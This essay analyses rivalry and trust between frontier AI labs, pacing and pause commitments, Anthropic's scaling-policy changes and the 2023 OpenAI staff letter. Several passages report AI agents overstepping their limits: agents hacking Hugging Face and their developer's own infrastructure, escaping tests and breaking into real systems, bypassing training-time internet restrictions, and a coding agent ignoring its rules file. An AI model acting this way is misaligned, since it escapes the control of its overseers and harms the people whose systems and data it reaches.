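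Amodei's second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, has more than 4,000 words. Zarkesh complained that it gave OpenAI's disclosure a single sentence, which he found extremely dismissive. His complaint is harsh, because Amodei welcomed OpenAI's metric as a step towards a common measure of capability, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Amodei also had some reason to be brief, since his main subjects were legislation and Anthropic's own commitments.

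But Zarkesh has a point about the essay's emphasis. Amodei explained the race to the top by describing how other companies come to match Anthropic. When candidates join because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In that passage he gave no example of Anthropic following a rival, though he had told Froman that this sometimes happens and OpenAI had just provided a good example.

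On 4 December Anthropic followed OpenAI when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss curve "in kind" in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called Pachocki's article "a valuable contribution" and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures, though he also saw three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit. This is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders can recognise a rival's good conduct, since they copied it even though that meant giving up some secrecy. Kaplan's article came three days after Zarkesh's letter, but he presented it as a reply to Pachocki, and Anthropic probably needed longer than three days to prepare the data.

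OpenAI's Altman and Brockman were no more generous to Anthropic in the essay they published a few hours after Amodei's. They wrote that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They also cited the "real competitive cost" of pausing some of OpenAI's work in September.

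By then Anthropic had let METR review its internal data and interview its staff, had begun working with embedded evaluators, and had said it would delay training its next model. None of this appears in the NDTV Profit and People Matters summaries of the OpenAI essay. Altman and Brockman may have finished writing before they heard about the delay, but METR had reported on its review weeks earlier. Pachocki did acknowledge Anthropic by linking to Amodei's September essay in his own post, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

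OpenAI's staff could also explain away Anthropic's good conduct. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Someone who already distrusted Anthropic could conclude that the delay had cost it nothing. But the price may have risen for other reasons, and Amodei could not have counted on the rise.

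### Good reasons for distrust

Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI began with its co-founders' experience. All seven had worked at OpenAI, often in senior jobs, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. They knew Altman and his colleagues far better than most critics do. But they left around 2020, when OpenAI was much smaller, and most of Anthropic's current staff have had to take their word for what it was like.

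Staff also hear privately what Amodei thinks of rivals. He often writes employees long messages that almost never leak, according to Heath (2026) in *Dario's big leak*. One that did leak, in March 2026, concerned the dispute with the Pentagon and contained the phrase "sort of a gullible bunch". Heath thought it showed how Amodei really felt about OpenAI. Employees who learn about OpenAI from a founder and colleagues who left it get a well-informed but one-sided account, because people who were happy at OpenAI are less likely to be working at Anthropic.

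OpenAI's recent record gives more reason for distrust. *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns* (Pfeiffer and Huo, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents went rogue over several months in 2026. One group hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and another compromised part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Independent researchers alleged further escapes that OpenAI had not disclosed. OpenAI later published a useful graph, but an Anthropic employee would still be foolish to ignore this record.

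She would also have to count Anthropic's own incidents. The two companies announced within about a week of each other that their models had escaped from tests and broken into real computer systems, and the safety researchers whose views Pfeiffer and Huo reported thought neither company was prepared. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, including one about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that misconfigured tests, rather than misaligned goals, best explained its incidents. Anthropic later backed away from that explanation. An employee who found it convincing could ask herself whether she would have accepted it from OpenAI.

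Amodei replied to Calvin with a list of safety decisions that had cost Anthropic money or slowed it down, such as its strict filtering of biology questions and its refusal to sell to Chinese companies. He pointed out, correctly, that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. The same is true of OpenAI's disclosure. If Anthropic's sacrifices deserve to be taken at face value unless there is evidence against them, its rivals' sacrifices do too.

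There is also a technical reason to be wary of Pachocki's proposal. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which makes each token easier to predict and lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one model divides the passage into 1,250 tokens, its loss per token is 0.80. If the other divides it into 1,500, its loss per token is 0.67. A limit of 0.70 would stop the second model but not the first. A simple limit on loss per token would therefore hold Anthropic back before OpenAI.

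This is a good reason to reject a careless version of the limit, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI was acting in bad faith. Pachocki listed the difficulty of comparing labs as the first weakness of his measure, and he wanted to combine the measure with others. Measuring the loss per character rather than per token would remove this bias, though labs would still have to agree on a common test. Pachocki's figures come from predicting OpenAI's own code, which outsiders can't see.

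A loss limit would also miss much of what makes models more capable. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Almost all of its progress in that period came from later stages of training, such as teaching models to reason step by step. A lab could therefore respect a limit on loss and still build far more powerful systems, as Pachocki also admitted. Manheim and Mowshowitz have no frontier lab's lead to defend, so their objections are better evidence of the proposal's flaws than the same objections from an Anthropic employee would be.

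Pachocki's earlier conduct is some evidence that he meant it. Like Amodei, he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, as Willison noted. In September he called for companies to coordinate on slowing development and said he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". He had said the same thing for months and then gave up a trade secret to support it, which makes publicity a less likely motive.

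### What would change an employee's mind?

A columnist writing in Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* accused Anthropic of "some of the most unfalsifiable circular logic to ever come out of Silicon Valley". The accusation is too strong for the "better us" argument itself, which measurements of risk could in principle refute, but it fits one way of defending the argument. An Anthropic employee can take bad behavior by OpenAI as evidence that the world needs Anthropic, and good behavior as evidence that Anthropic is influencing OpenAI and the race to the top is working. Someone who reasons this way will never see OpenAI's conduct as a reason to doubt her own company's role.

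A lab's influence sometimes does explain why a rival improved, as it did when Altman promised to match Amodei's offer on embedded evaluators. Even so, if B has become nearly as safe as A, A's lead is worth less from now on, which weakens the argument for leading. A's staff could still argue that B would slip back if A stopped setting an example, but they would need evidence for that.

One safeguard is to decide in advance what a rival would have to do to earn more trust. An employee might have written down at the start of 2026 that she would trust OpenAI more if it halted important work for safety reasons, released sensitive data or agreed to admit outside evaluators. By December OpenAI had done the first two and promised to admit evaluators. It had also had the worst agent escapes in the industry, so she might reasonably have ended the year trusting it less, but she should have taken both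 the good and the bad news into account.

Researchers could also test for bias directly by describing safety measures to staff at several labs, varying which company they name as the source of each measure, and asking how much the measure reveals about that company's intentions. If Anthropic's staff rated publishing loss figures more favorably when told that Anthropic had done it first, the difference would measure their bias. Staff at OpenAI might likewise favor OpenAI. Without such a test, Zarkesh's account of the culture is plausible but unproven.

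Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, gave a more mixed explanation of why developers carry on. Writing in a personal capacity after Coxon resigned, he cited commercial incentives as well as "a belief that they are in a race with other, less responsible AI developers". He was describing AI developers in general, so he may have thought the belief was common outside Anthropic too. If he is right, some staff would carry on even if they learned to trust their rivals.

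### Distrust without a race

Even if a lab is right to distrust its rivals, it doesn't follow that it must stay ahead of them. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that slowing down could leave everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up". According to Calvin's list, it also said after the White House accord, a voluntary safety agreement that leading labs signed in September, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei took a milder view in a note to his second essay, which says that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz emphasized this point, because if a lab can get its rivals to improve from second or joint first place, it has less reason to speed up the field by extending its lead.

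Someone who distrusts a rival can instead ask for rules that bind every lab, as Amodei did when he called for legislation. Such rules require less trust between labs than Zarkesh thought. In the two-lab example, a slowdown by both labs lowered the risk even though each lab's staff thought the other was more dangerous. The slowdown would work as long as each lab could check that the other was keeping to it.

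Trust matters more when nobody can check whether a rival has stopped. Whether A should leave the race then depends partly on the chance that B would stop too. Staff at A who refuse to believe anything good about B will put that chance at zero, and will never find out if they were wrong. OpenAI's proposal does not solve this problem, because Altman and Brockman did not say who would verify that a lab was respecting the limits or what would happen if it broke them.

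## Promises to stop or slow down, and what became of them

The "better us" argument conflicts with a promise to stop. Suppose lab A in the two-lab example has promised to stop training if AI turns out to be more dangerous than it thought. New evidence then leads A's staff to raise their estimate of A's own risk from 10 to 20 per cent. B builds similar systems by similar methods, so they also raise B's risk, from 20 to 30 per cent. If A stays in the race, the total risk is 29 per cent, which is the average of 20 and 30 plus 4 points for race pressure. If A stops alone, it is 30 per cent. Staying in the race still looks one point better, as it did before the new evidence.

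The "better us than them" argument compares labs, so bad news about AI in general doesn't change its conclusion. Only bad news about their own lab in particular could change the minds of people who accept it. When a promise to stop falls due, leaders who accept the argument will therefore tend to think that keeping it would do harm, even if they made it sincerely. Until then, the promise is useful because it reassures recruits, regulators and the company's own worried staff.

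### OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause

OpenAI first published its Charter in April 2018, as Willison notes. In it, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

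The promise was unusually generous, but OpenAI kept control of when it would apply, naming nobody else to judge whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously or had an even chance of success. Staff who distrust every rival will never find one that qualifies. The promise also depends on one project pulling clearly ahead. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and with labs that close, OpenAI could always say that no rival was about to build AGI first.

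Amodei, who later became OpenAI's rival, still worked there in 2019 when it was negotiating an investment from Microsoft. He gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with preserving this clause at the top, according to a New Yorker article quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing in June, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. He recalled thinking that "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". When he confronted Altman, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him.

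This is largely Amodei's account, and Tech Brew traces part of it to his notes. The provision gave an investor with a large stake in OpenAI's success a veto over a merger, the most obvious way to keep the promise. The clause still stood, since OpenAI could have stopped competing with a rival and lent it researchers without merging. Amodei left the following year.

OpenAI was still citing the clause in 2023, when *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed it beside the cap on investors' returns as a way of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI has since given up the cap. Altman left the clause out of the new principles he published for the company in April 2026. He also promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why" the company's principles change, but he didn't explain the omission.

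OpenAI's Charter was still on its website in June 2026, with the clause about stepping aside for a safer project intact, and Altman had not withdrawn it. Desmarais (2026) therefore goes a little too far in concluding, in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman's principles did add a different expectation, that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. In that case everyone would wait together and OpenAI would keep its place, rather than give it up to a rival as it would under the Charter.

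OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. It came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, when the board that had just dismissed Altman approached Anthropic about a merger and Anthropic declined. The approach came out of a leadership crisis at OpenAI, and the board did not claim that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Anthropic's earliest disputed promise has no official text. In *Core views* (March 2023), the company wrote that it did not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress, and mentioned that it had earlier delayed releasing Claude. These statements describe an attitude and a past decision, but do not commit Anthropic to anything.

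On 4 March 2024 Anthropic released the Claude 3 models and announced that the largest, Opus, beat its competitors on most common benchmarks. This surprised some people who had talked to Amodei in earlier years. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, said he had come away from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 thinking that Anthropic would train frontier models for research but release only its second-best, and would wait for someone else to raise the standard before catching up. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic, had formed a similar impression. The Effective Altruism Forum critic mentioned earlier made the same complaint on behalf of early staff.

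Anthropic's defenders can fairly reply that the company never published such a promise. The commitments it published in its Responsible Scaling Policy limited how dangerous a model could be without safeguards, regardless of how it ranked against rivals. Claude 3 also probably did not move the frontier much, since GPT-4 was already a year old when Opus narrowly beat it. Anthropic's later releases are harder to defend this way.

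Several people reported the same impression, which is fair evidence that Amodei conveyed it but doesn't show that he meant it as a commitment. Most employees could not check what he had said in private. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2022 because she thought it would stay one step behind had no document to show her managers in 2024. No release had clearly broken a promise, so there was no obvious moment to object or resign.

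### The Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to version 3.0

Anthropic put its next promise in writing in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which borrowed the idea of graded safety levels from biology laboratories. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, a model at AI Safety Level 2, or ASL-2, may give instructions for making biological weapons, but not reliably and in no more detail than an internet search. An ASL-3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use such a weapon. Each level requires stronger safeguards. If Anthropic could not put them in place at once, it had to take a temporary measure, such as deliberately weakening the model or postponing its release. Anthropic also promised to pause training if its ability to build larger models outran its ability to make them safe.

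Many staff were proud of this. In October 2023 Hubinger wrote that scaling policies were "pauses done right". He thought a demand to pause AI was too vague unless it specified what would start and end the pause, as a scaling policy did. He also expected governments to find it easier to turn such commitments into law once labs had made them voluntarily.

The policy's first serious test came in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was days from release when members of Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that people might use it to make biological weapons. Competitors were hurrying out their own models, and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told his staff to take the time they needed to test the model. After almost a week they concluded that it was less powerful than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay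 "painful". According to a Bloomberg article reproduced on Readwise, slowing down was "effectively what Amodei had promised to do" when he helped found Anthropic.

The episode shows that the policy could slow a release, and that staff who brought evidence to Amodei could get him to act on it. But the delay was about a week. Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. About a week earlier, it narrowed its security standard for that level so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. In October 2024 it had already widened the exception for competitors' behaviour. Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the policy, and staff had no vote.

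Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause when safeguards were inadequate. Kaplan said that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself while its competitors were "blazing ahead", and that stopping would not have helped anyone. Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider delaying a dangerous model only if it had a significant lead over its rivals. In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

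The "better us" argument supports this change. A lab several months ahead can pause without being overtaken, so its pause does the world little harm, whereas a lab level with its rivals loses ground as soon as it stops. But Anthropic also limited its restraint to the times when it gives up least by pausing. If American labs rarely lead one another by more than a few months, the condition will rarely be met, and it is least likely to be met in a close race, when labs are hurrying most.

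Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and is married to Daniela Amodei, defended it in a post under his own name. He said he had been pushing for the change for about a year. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers did not adopt similar rules. But he accepted that people had understood the policy as a commitment to pause alone if necessary, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. His candour is to his credit, but it also supports the critics, because it means the company had recruited staff and won praise with a stronger promise than it thought it had made.

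Removing the automatic pause may make Anthropic's risk reports more honest, which is a better defence of the change than the company's right to revise its own document. Anthropic often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. If crossing it means stopping the company's most important project, the people who interpret those tests have a strong reason to read unclear results as reassuring. Outsiders can check whether the reports became more honest by comparing those from before and after February 2026, though they would need to know what the company left out.

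Critics can answer that Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and that it wrote an exception for an "extreme emergency" into the first version because it had already imagined a rival racing ahead without safeguards. A promise to pause matters only if it holds when rivals are moving fast, because a company without close rivals doesn't need a promise to make it pause. Anthropic can still be defended on the grounds that it expected governments to have acted by the time of the rewrite, and they mostly had not. Zarkesh, who left about six months after the rewrite, described the bar for letting Anthropic fall behind as very high.

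### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic had not promised to hold back its best model, but by Amodei's account it began doing so in February 2026, the month it dropped the pledge. The model, Claude Mythos, was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The Information reported that Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April 2026 but kept it from the public. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #172*, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June with strong safeguards.

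Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes this remark and complains that he made it months after the fact. The complaint is fair about the size of the lead, which nobody outside Anthropic could measure. But outsiders could see that Anthropic had a powerful model and was not selling it to them, so the delay itself is easier to verify than anything else Anthropic has done to slow down.

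Anthropic made this decision while it was ahead, in line with version 3.0. Selected customers could still use the model, so the company kept some of the revenue. When OpenAI limited its own GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners that summer, Altman told staff that the federal government had asked it to. A government request can therefore also slow a lab, even one whose leaders would not have chosen to wait.

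### Amodei's two essays on pacing

Amodei then argued that the whole field should go more slowly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, had warned that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, might increase the risk of humans losing control. That month the company offered to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed this as an offer Anthropic would never have to keep.

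On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He still thought the 2023 calls for a pause had been premature. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, summarises his reasons. The models of 2023 could not act as coherent agents or carry out cyberattacks, and studying their alignment had felt to him like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Two things had changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up AI development across the industry, including at Anthropic, and in the Hugging Face incident OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared what a more capable swarm with the same faults would do.

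He also admitted a weakness in Anthropic's reports on its own models. Although they ran to hundreds of pages, he wrote, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He therefore argued for letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The same argument applies to a company's account of its own pauses.

In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for American legislation, which he described as a minimum. He wanted risk assessments for commercial models, mandatory testing by government agencies or bodies they license, embedded evaluators, and the power to block the training or release of a model that passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. He also wanted the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. Freedom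 Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compared this wait to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

The power to block training that lacks adequate safety is very close to the pledge Anthropic had removed from its policy nine months earlier. Amodei wanted the rule to apply to every lab and would not accept it for Anthropic alone. This is consistent in the two-lab example, because binding both labs lowers the risk, while binding only A may raise it. But the law does not exist yet, and neither version currently binds any lab.

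In the other part he described what Anthropic had done without waiting for Congress. It had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. It had put off full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones until it could detect misuse better. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it could still use it for safety research.

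He also answered the people who want AI development to stop altogether. WPXI quotes him as writing that he believed it was possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is the broadest promise Anthropic's leaders have made, and its trigger is the least precise. In 2023 the company named tests that would require a pause, but now the only trigger is a change in the leaders' own belief. The "better us" argument gives them a reason to resist that change, since stopping would leave the field to companies they trust less.

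### What the delays cost

Anthropic had already told investors about the pretraining delay. In its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, it wrote on 26 October that it had "recently" delayed pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft. Anyone who steals the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has the model. In the risk section, Anthropic warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue.

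The filing is better evidence than the essay because a company can be sued over a false statement in a prospectus. Anthropic therefore probably did delay something, as Tech Trenches concedes. The filing also shows that Anthropic regarded the delay as a cost before anyone praised the company for it. But nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic will decide when the work is good enough. METR had reviewed the company's internal data and could in principle confirm the dates, although its published findings were about how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

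METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so if the six-week delay stopped all progress, it would set the company back as far as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025. But the delay doesn't stop all progress. OpenAI's loss figures showed how far a lab can go by improving later stages of training while pretraining hardly changes, and Anthropic could keep doing that work during the delay. It also kept selling new products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

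Anthropic got better security in return. Staff it moved to security and monitoring found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. If those issues were serious, the company had good commercial reason to fix them anyway, because a stolen model is a commercial loss. The share price is a poor guide to the cost, since index funds had to buy the stock on the day of the announcement. For the same reason, it is weak evidence for Tech Trenches' suspicion that Anthropic timed its safety news to suit its new shareholders.

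The 14-day rule requires less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants the law to require, and he called it an experiment and a "first small step". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about it. He had earlier compared the AI industry to a car travelling through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. After the second essay he thought 85 was more accurate. He imagined that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of capability, in which case the rule would add only 84 days.

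The rule is also hard to check. Research on alignment and research on capabilities often use the same experiments, and Anthropic decides which is which. The blog Tech Trenches compares the rule to a rules file that tells a coding agent what not to do. The blogger's own agent had twice ignored a rule written in capital letters. Anthropic's staff are more reliable than that agent, and some would probably object if a manager relabelled forbidden work as safety research. Outsiders would have to rely on those employees, or on embedded evaluators who could see how the company uses the model.

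Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objected to the scale of the plan. He makes forecasts at the AI Futures Project with Kokotajlo, and he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objected from the other side. He thought Amodei had spent pages on controlling AI and none on controlling the officials who would hold the power to switch it off. He also expected that rules only rich labs can afford to follow would protect those labs from competition.

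### OpenAI's pauses and Google's releases

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed accidents. In August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported. In September it halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models. By then an agent had bypassed its internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot, exposing users' images, and agents had gained unauthorised access to government websites. It was unclear whether the pause had ended when Altman and Brockman wrote in November about the competitive disadvantage it caused, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

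On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns raised by its own researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. This is the best example in 2026 of staff raising concerns before OpenAI gave up a release. But managers made the decision, at a time when regulators, senators and journalists were already asking about the company's escaped agents. Nobody has shown how much the researchers' objections would have achieved without that attention.

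Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI didn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, but not why. OpenAI probably lost little by not releasing it. By early December, Mowshowitz's *AI #197* described its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the latest frontier model. He found it clever but in many ways less useful than its predecessors.

Google did not announce a comparable pause. Between mid-October and 18 November it released four Gemini 4 models, and it claimed that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on a leading index of coding agents. In September Logan Kilpatrick, who works on Google's AI products, had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google also had reason for caution. That month, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, it disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May.

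Google's releases are weak evidence that restraint only helps the least cautious lab, though staff at Anthropic and OpenAI who believe the "better us" argument could take them as proof. Google may have planned the releases long before its rivals slowed down, in which case the pauses gave it an opening but didn't cause it to hurry. If it did gain ground, the gain looks like weeks or a few months, about what Anthropic said it gave up over Mythos and survived. Amodei's proposed law would prevent a lab from carrying on as Google did.

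### Who decides when to fall behind

Leaders at both companies have been willing to give up some of their lead when they could choose when and how much, but much less willing to keep promises that took that choice away. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause in the same month that, by Amodei's account, it began holding back Mythos. OpenAI left out its promise to help a safer rival, and a few months later it shelved a model that was ready to release.

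The distinction isn't perfect. The delay to Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from a written policy, and OpenAI's pauses came after incidents it could hardly ignore. Discretion also has advantages. A rule written in 2023 could not have accounted for Mythos, whose main danger was hacking, and Anthropic held it back longer than it had delayed any model under the old policy.

A sacrifice a company makes while ahead is weak evidence of what it would do while behind. Anthropic had a lead of several months when it held Mythos back. If Google's claims about Gemini 4 Neon are right, Anthropic may not have a lead now, so its current delay is a harder test than Mythos was. An employee who trusts Amodei because of Mythos has reason to ask whether he would make the same choice with Google in front, since version 3.0 does not oblige him to.

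Employees at both companies have had the most influence before the decision, when they found the danger and told the people in charge. Afterwards, they also know things that nobody else can check. Anthropic's security staff know whether the company had really planned to start pretraining in November and which of the 18,000 issues mattered. When the six weeks end in January, they will know whether Anthropic has finished the work or just lost patience. The company has not promised to ask them before it starts training, and they will have to decide what to do if it starts too soon.

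## Siding with leaders: the OpenAI staff letter of November 2023, and how much was money

Staff at a frontier lab can overturn a decision made at the top of their company within days if nearly all of them act together. OpenAI's staff did this in November 2023, but they did it to bring back the chief executive the board had fired, even though the board's job was to hold him to the mission.

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI at the time, and the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive of the commercial subsidiary that built and sold the models. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", according to *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026). The board also removed Brockman as a director, leaving four: Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who founded the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy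 researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

### The letter

Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reprints the staff's letter to these directors in full. The signers called OpenAI the world's leading AI company and wrote that their work on safety and governance shaped global norms. They said the way the board removed Altman and Brockman had undermined "our mission and company", and that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations. OpenAI's executives had proposed, as the best way to serve the mission, that the directors resign and appoint a "qualified board". InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* explains that within two days the board had instead replaced Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch.

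The signers warned that they might resign and join a new Microsoft subsidiary run by Altman and Brockman, where Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for all OpenAI employees. They said they would do this "imminently" unless every director resigned and both men returned.

Nearly 500 people had signed when Neowin reported the letter. By the end of Monday 20 November, 747 of 770 employees (97 per cent) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press could not confirm that all the signatures came from OpenAI employees, but later testimony confirmed two of the most surprising. Sutskever signed, although he had voted for the dismissal and the letter demanded his resignation too. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety and doubted that OpenAI was living up to its mission, also signed.

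OpenAI's Charter had already tied the mission to the company by claiming that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge to be effective. That weekend, staff also tied the company to its leaders. Once the letter was public, they posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" en masse, The Guardian reported. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that unless Altman and Brockman came back there would be "no OpenAI left to govern", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). If the mission depends on the company, the company depends on its people, and its people will follow Altman, then anyone who dismisses Altman damages the mission, even if he deserved it.

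The claim that OpenAI's staff would follow Altman was true only because they chose to follow him. If the 747 signers had been willing to work for Shear, OpenAI would have lost two executives and kept nearly everything else. Each signer could still correctly say that her colleagues would leave whatever she did and that the company could not survive without them. But together they could have kept it alive, as each group in the mouse experiment could have saved its mice.

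The threat also fits badly with the signers' praise for their company and its mission, because it meant leaving en masse for a company with no nonprofit board and no founding duty to benefit humanity. Some may have been bluffing, since they wrote only that they "may choose to resign". Those who meant it thought they could pursue the mission wherever Altman went.

### "Consistent with the mission"

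The signers' most damaging charge was that the directors had told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". They offered this as proof that the board was unfit. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, Sutskever said that Toner had made the remark, and in even more direct terms. He said she was responding to the executives' claim that OpenAI would collapse if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner was disagreeing with them about what the mission required, not announcing a plan. In December 2023, she told an interviewer that the board had dismissed Altman to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission.

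Toner's view follows from what a nonprofit is. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, told the jury in May 2026 that a nonprofit has no owners, that its directors owe loyalty to its purpose, and that they may dismiss the chief executive if they decide he isn't advancing that purpose. OpenAI had also promised in its Charter to stop competing with a safer project, which implies that its purpose could survive the loss of its place in the race. According to Marketing AI Institute, Sutskever testified that after Altman's dismissal Toner suggested merging OpenAI with Anthropic, though she publicly disputed this.

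A practical argument also supports Toner's position. If directors can never accept the loss of the company, anyone who can credibly threaten to wreck it can overrule them. They would lose their power over the chief executive just when they needed it.

The staff's case is strongest on what would have happened if OpenAI had collapsed. Its research would have continued, because hundreds of its people would have done the same work at Microsoft, which already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. Campbell testified that this was her only reason for signing. She thought Microsoft would be even less devoted to safety, and she understood that Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. Sutskever said in his deposition that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, but that in November 2023 his answer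 was definitely no. According to Fortune (2026), he told the jury that he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed.

The board and the staff were weighing different choices. The directors wanted OpenAI to carry on under someone else, but the staff's threat to leave took that option away. The directors then had to choose between Altman's team at OpenAI and Altman's team at Microsoft. In terms of the two-lab example, the rival lab and the race pressure are about the same either way, so it matters only whether his team would be more careful at OpenAI or at Microsoft. Someone who thought OpenAI's board restrained Altman had good reason to prefer OpenAI, but the signers also demanded that this board resign, which reduced the difference between the two.

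The directors' secrecy made the staff's interpretation easy to accept. They had a 52-page memo in which Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", but they didn't show it to the staff. Most employees had therefore seen no evidence against a chief executive they knew when they heard that a director was prepared to let their company collapse. Sutskever later said the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced.

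### How leaders get to decide what the mission means

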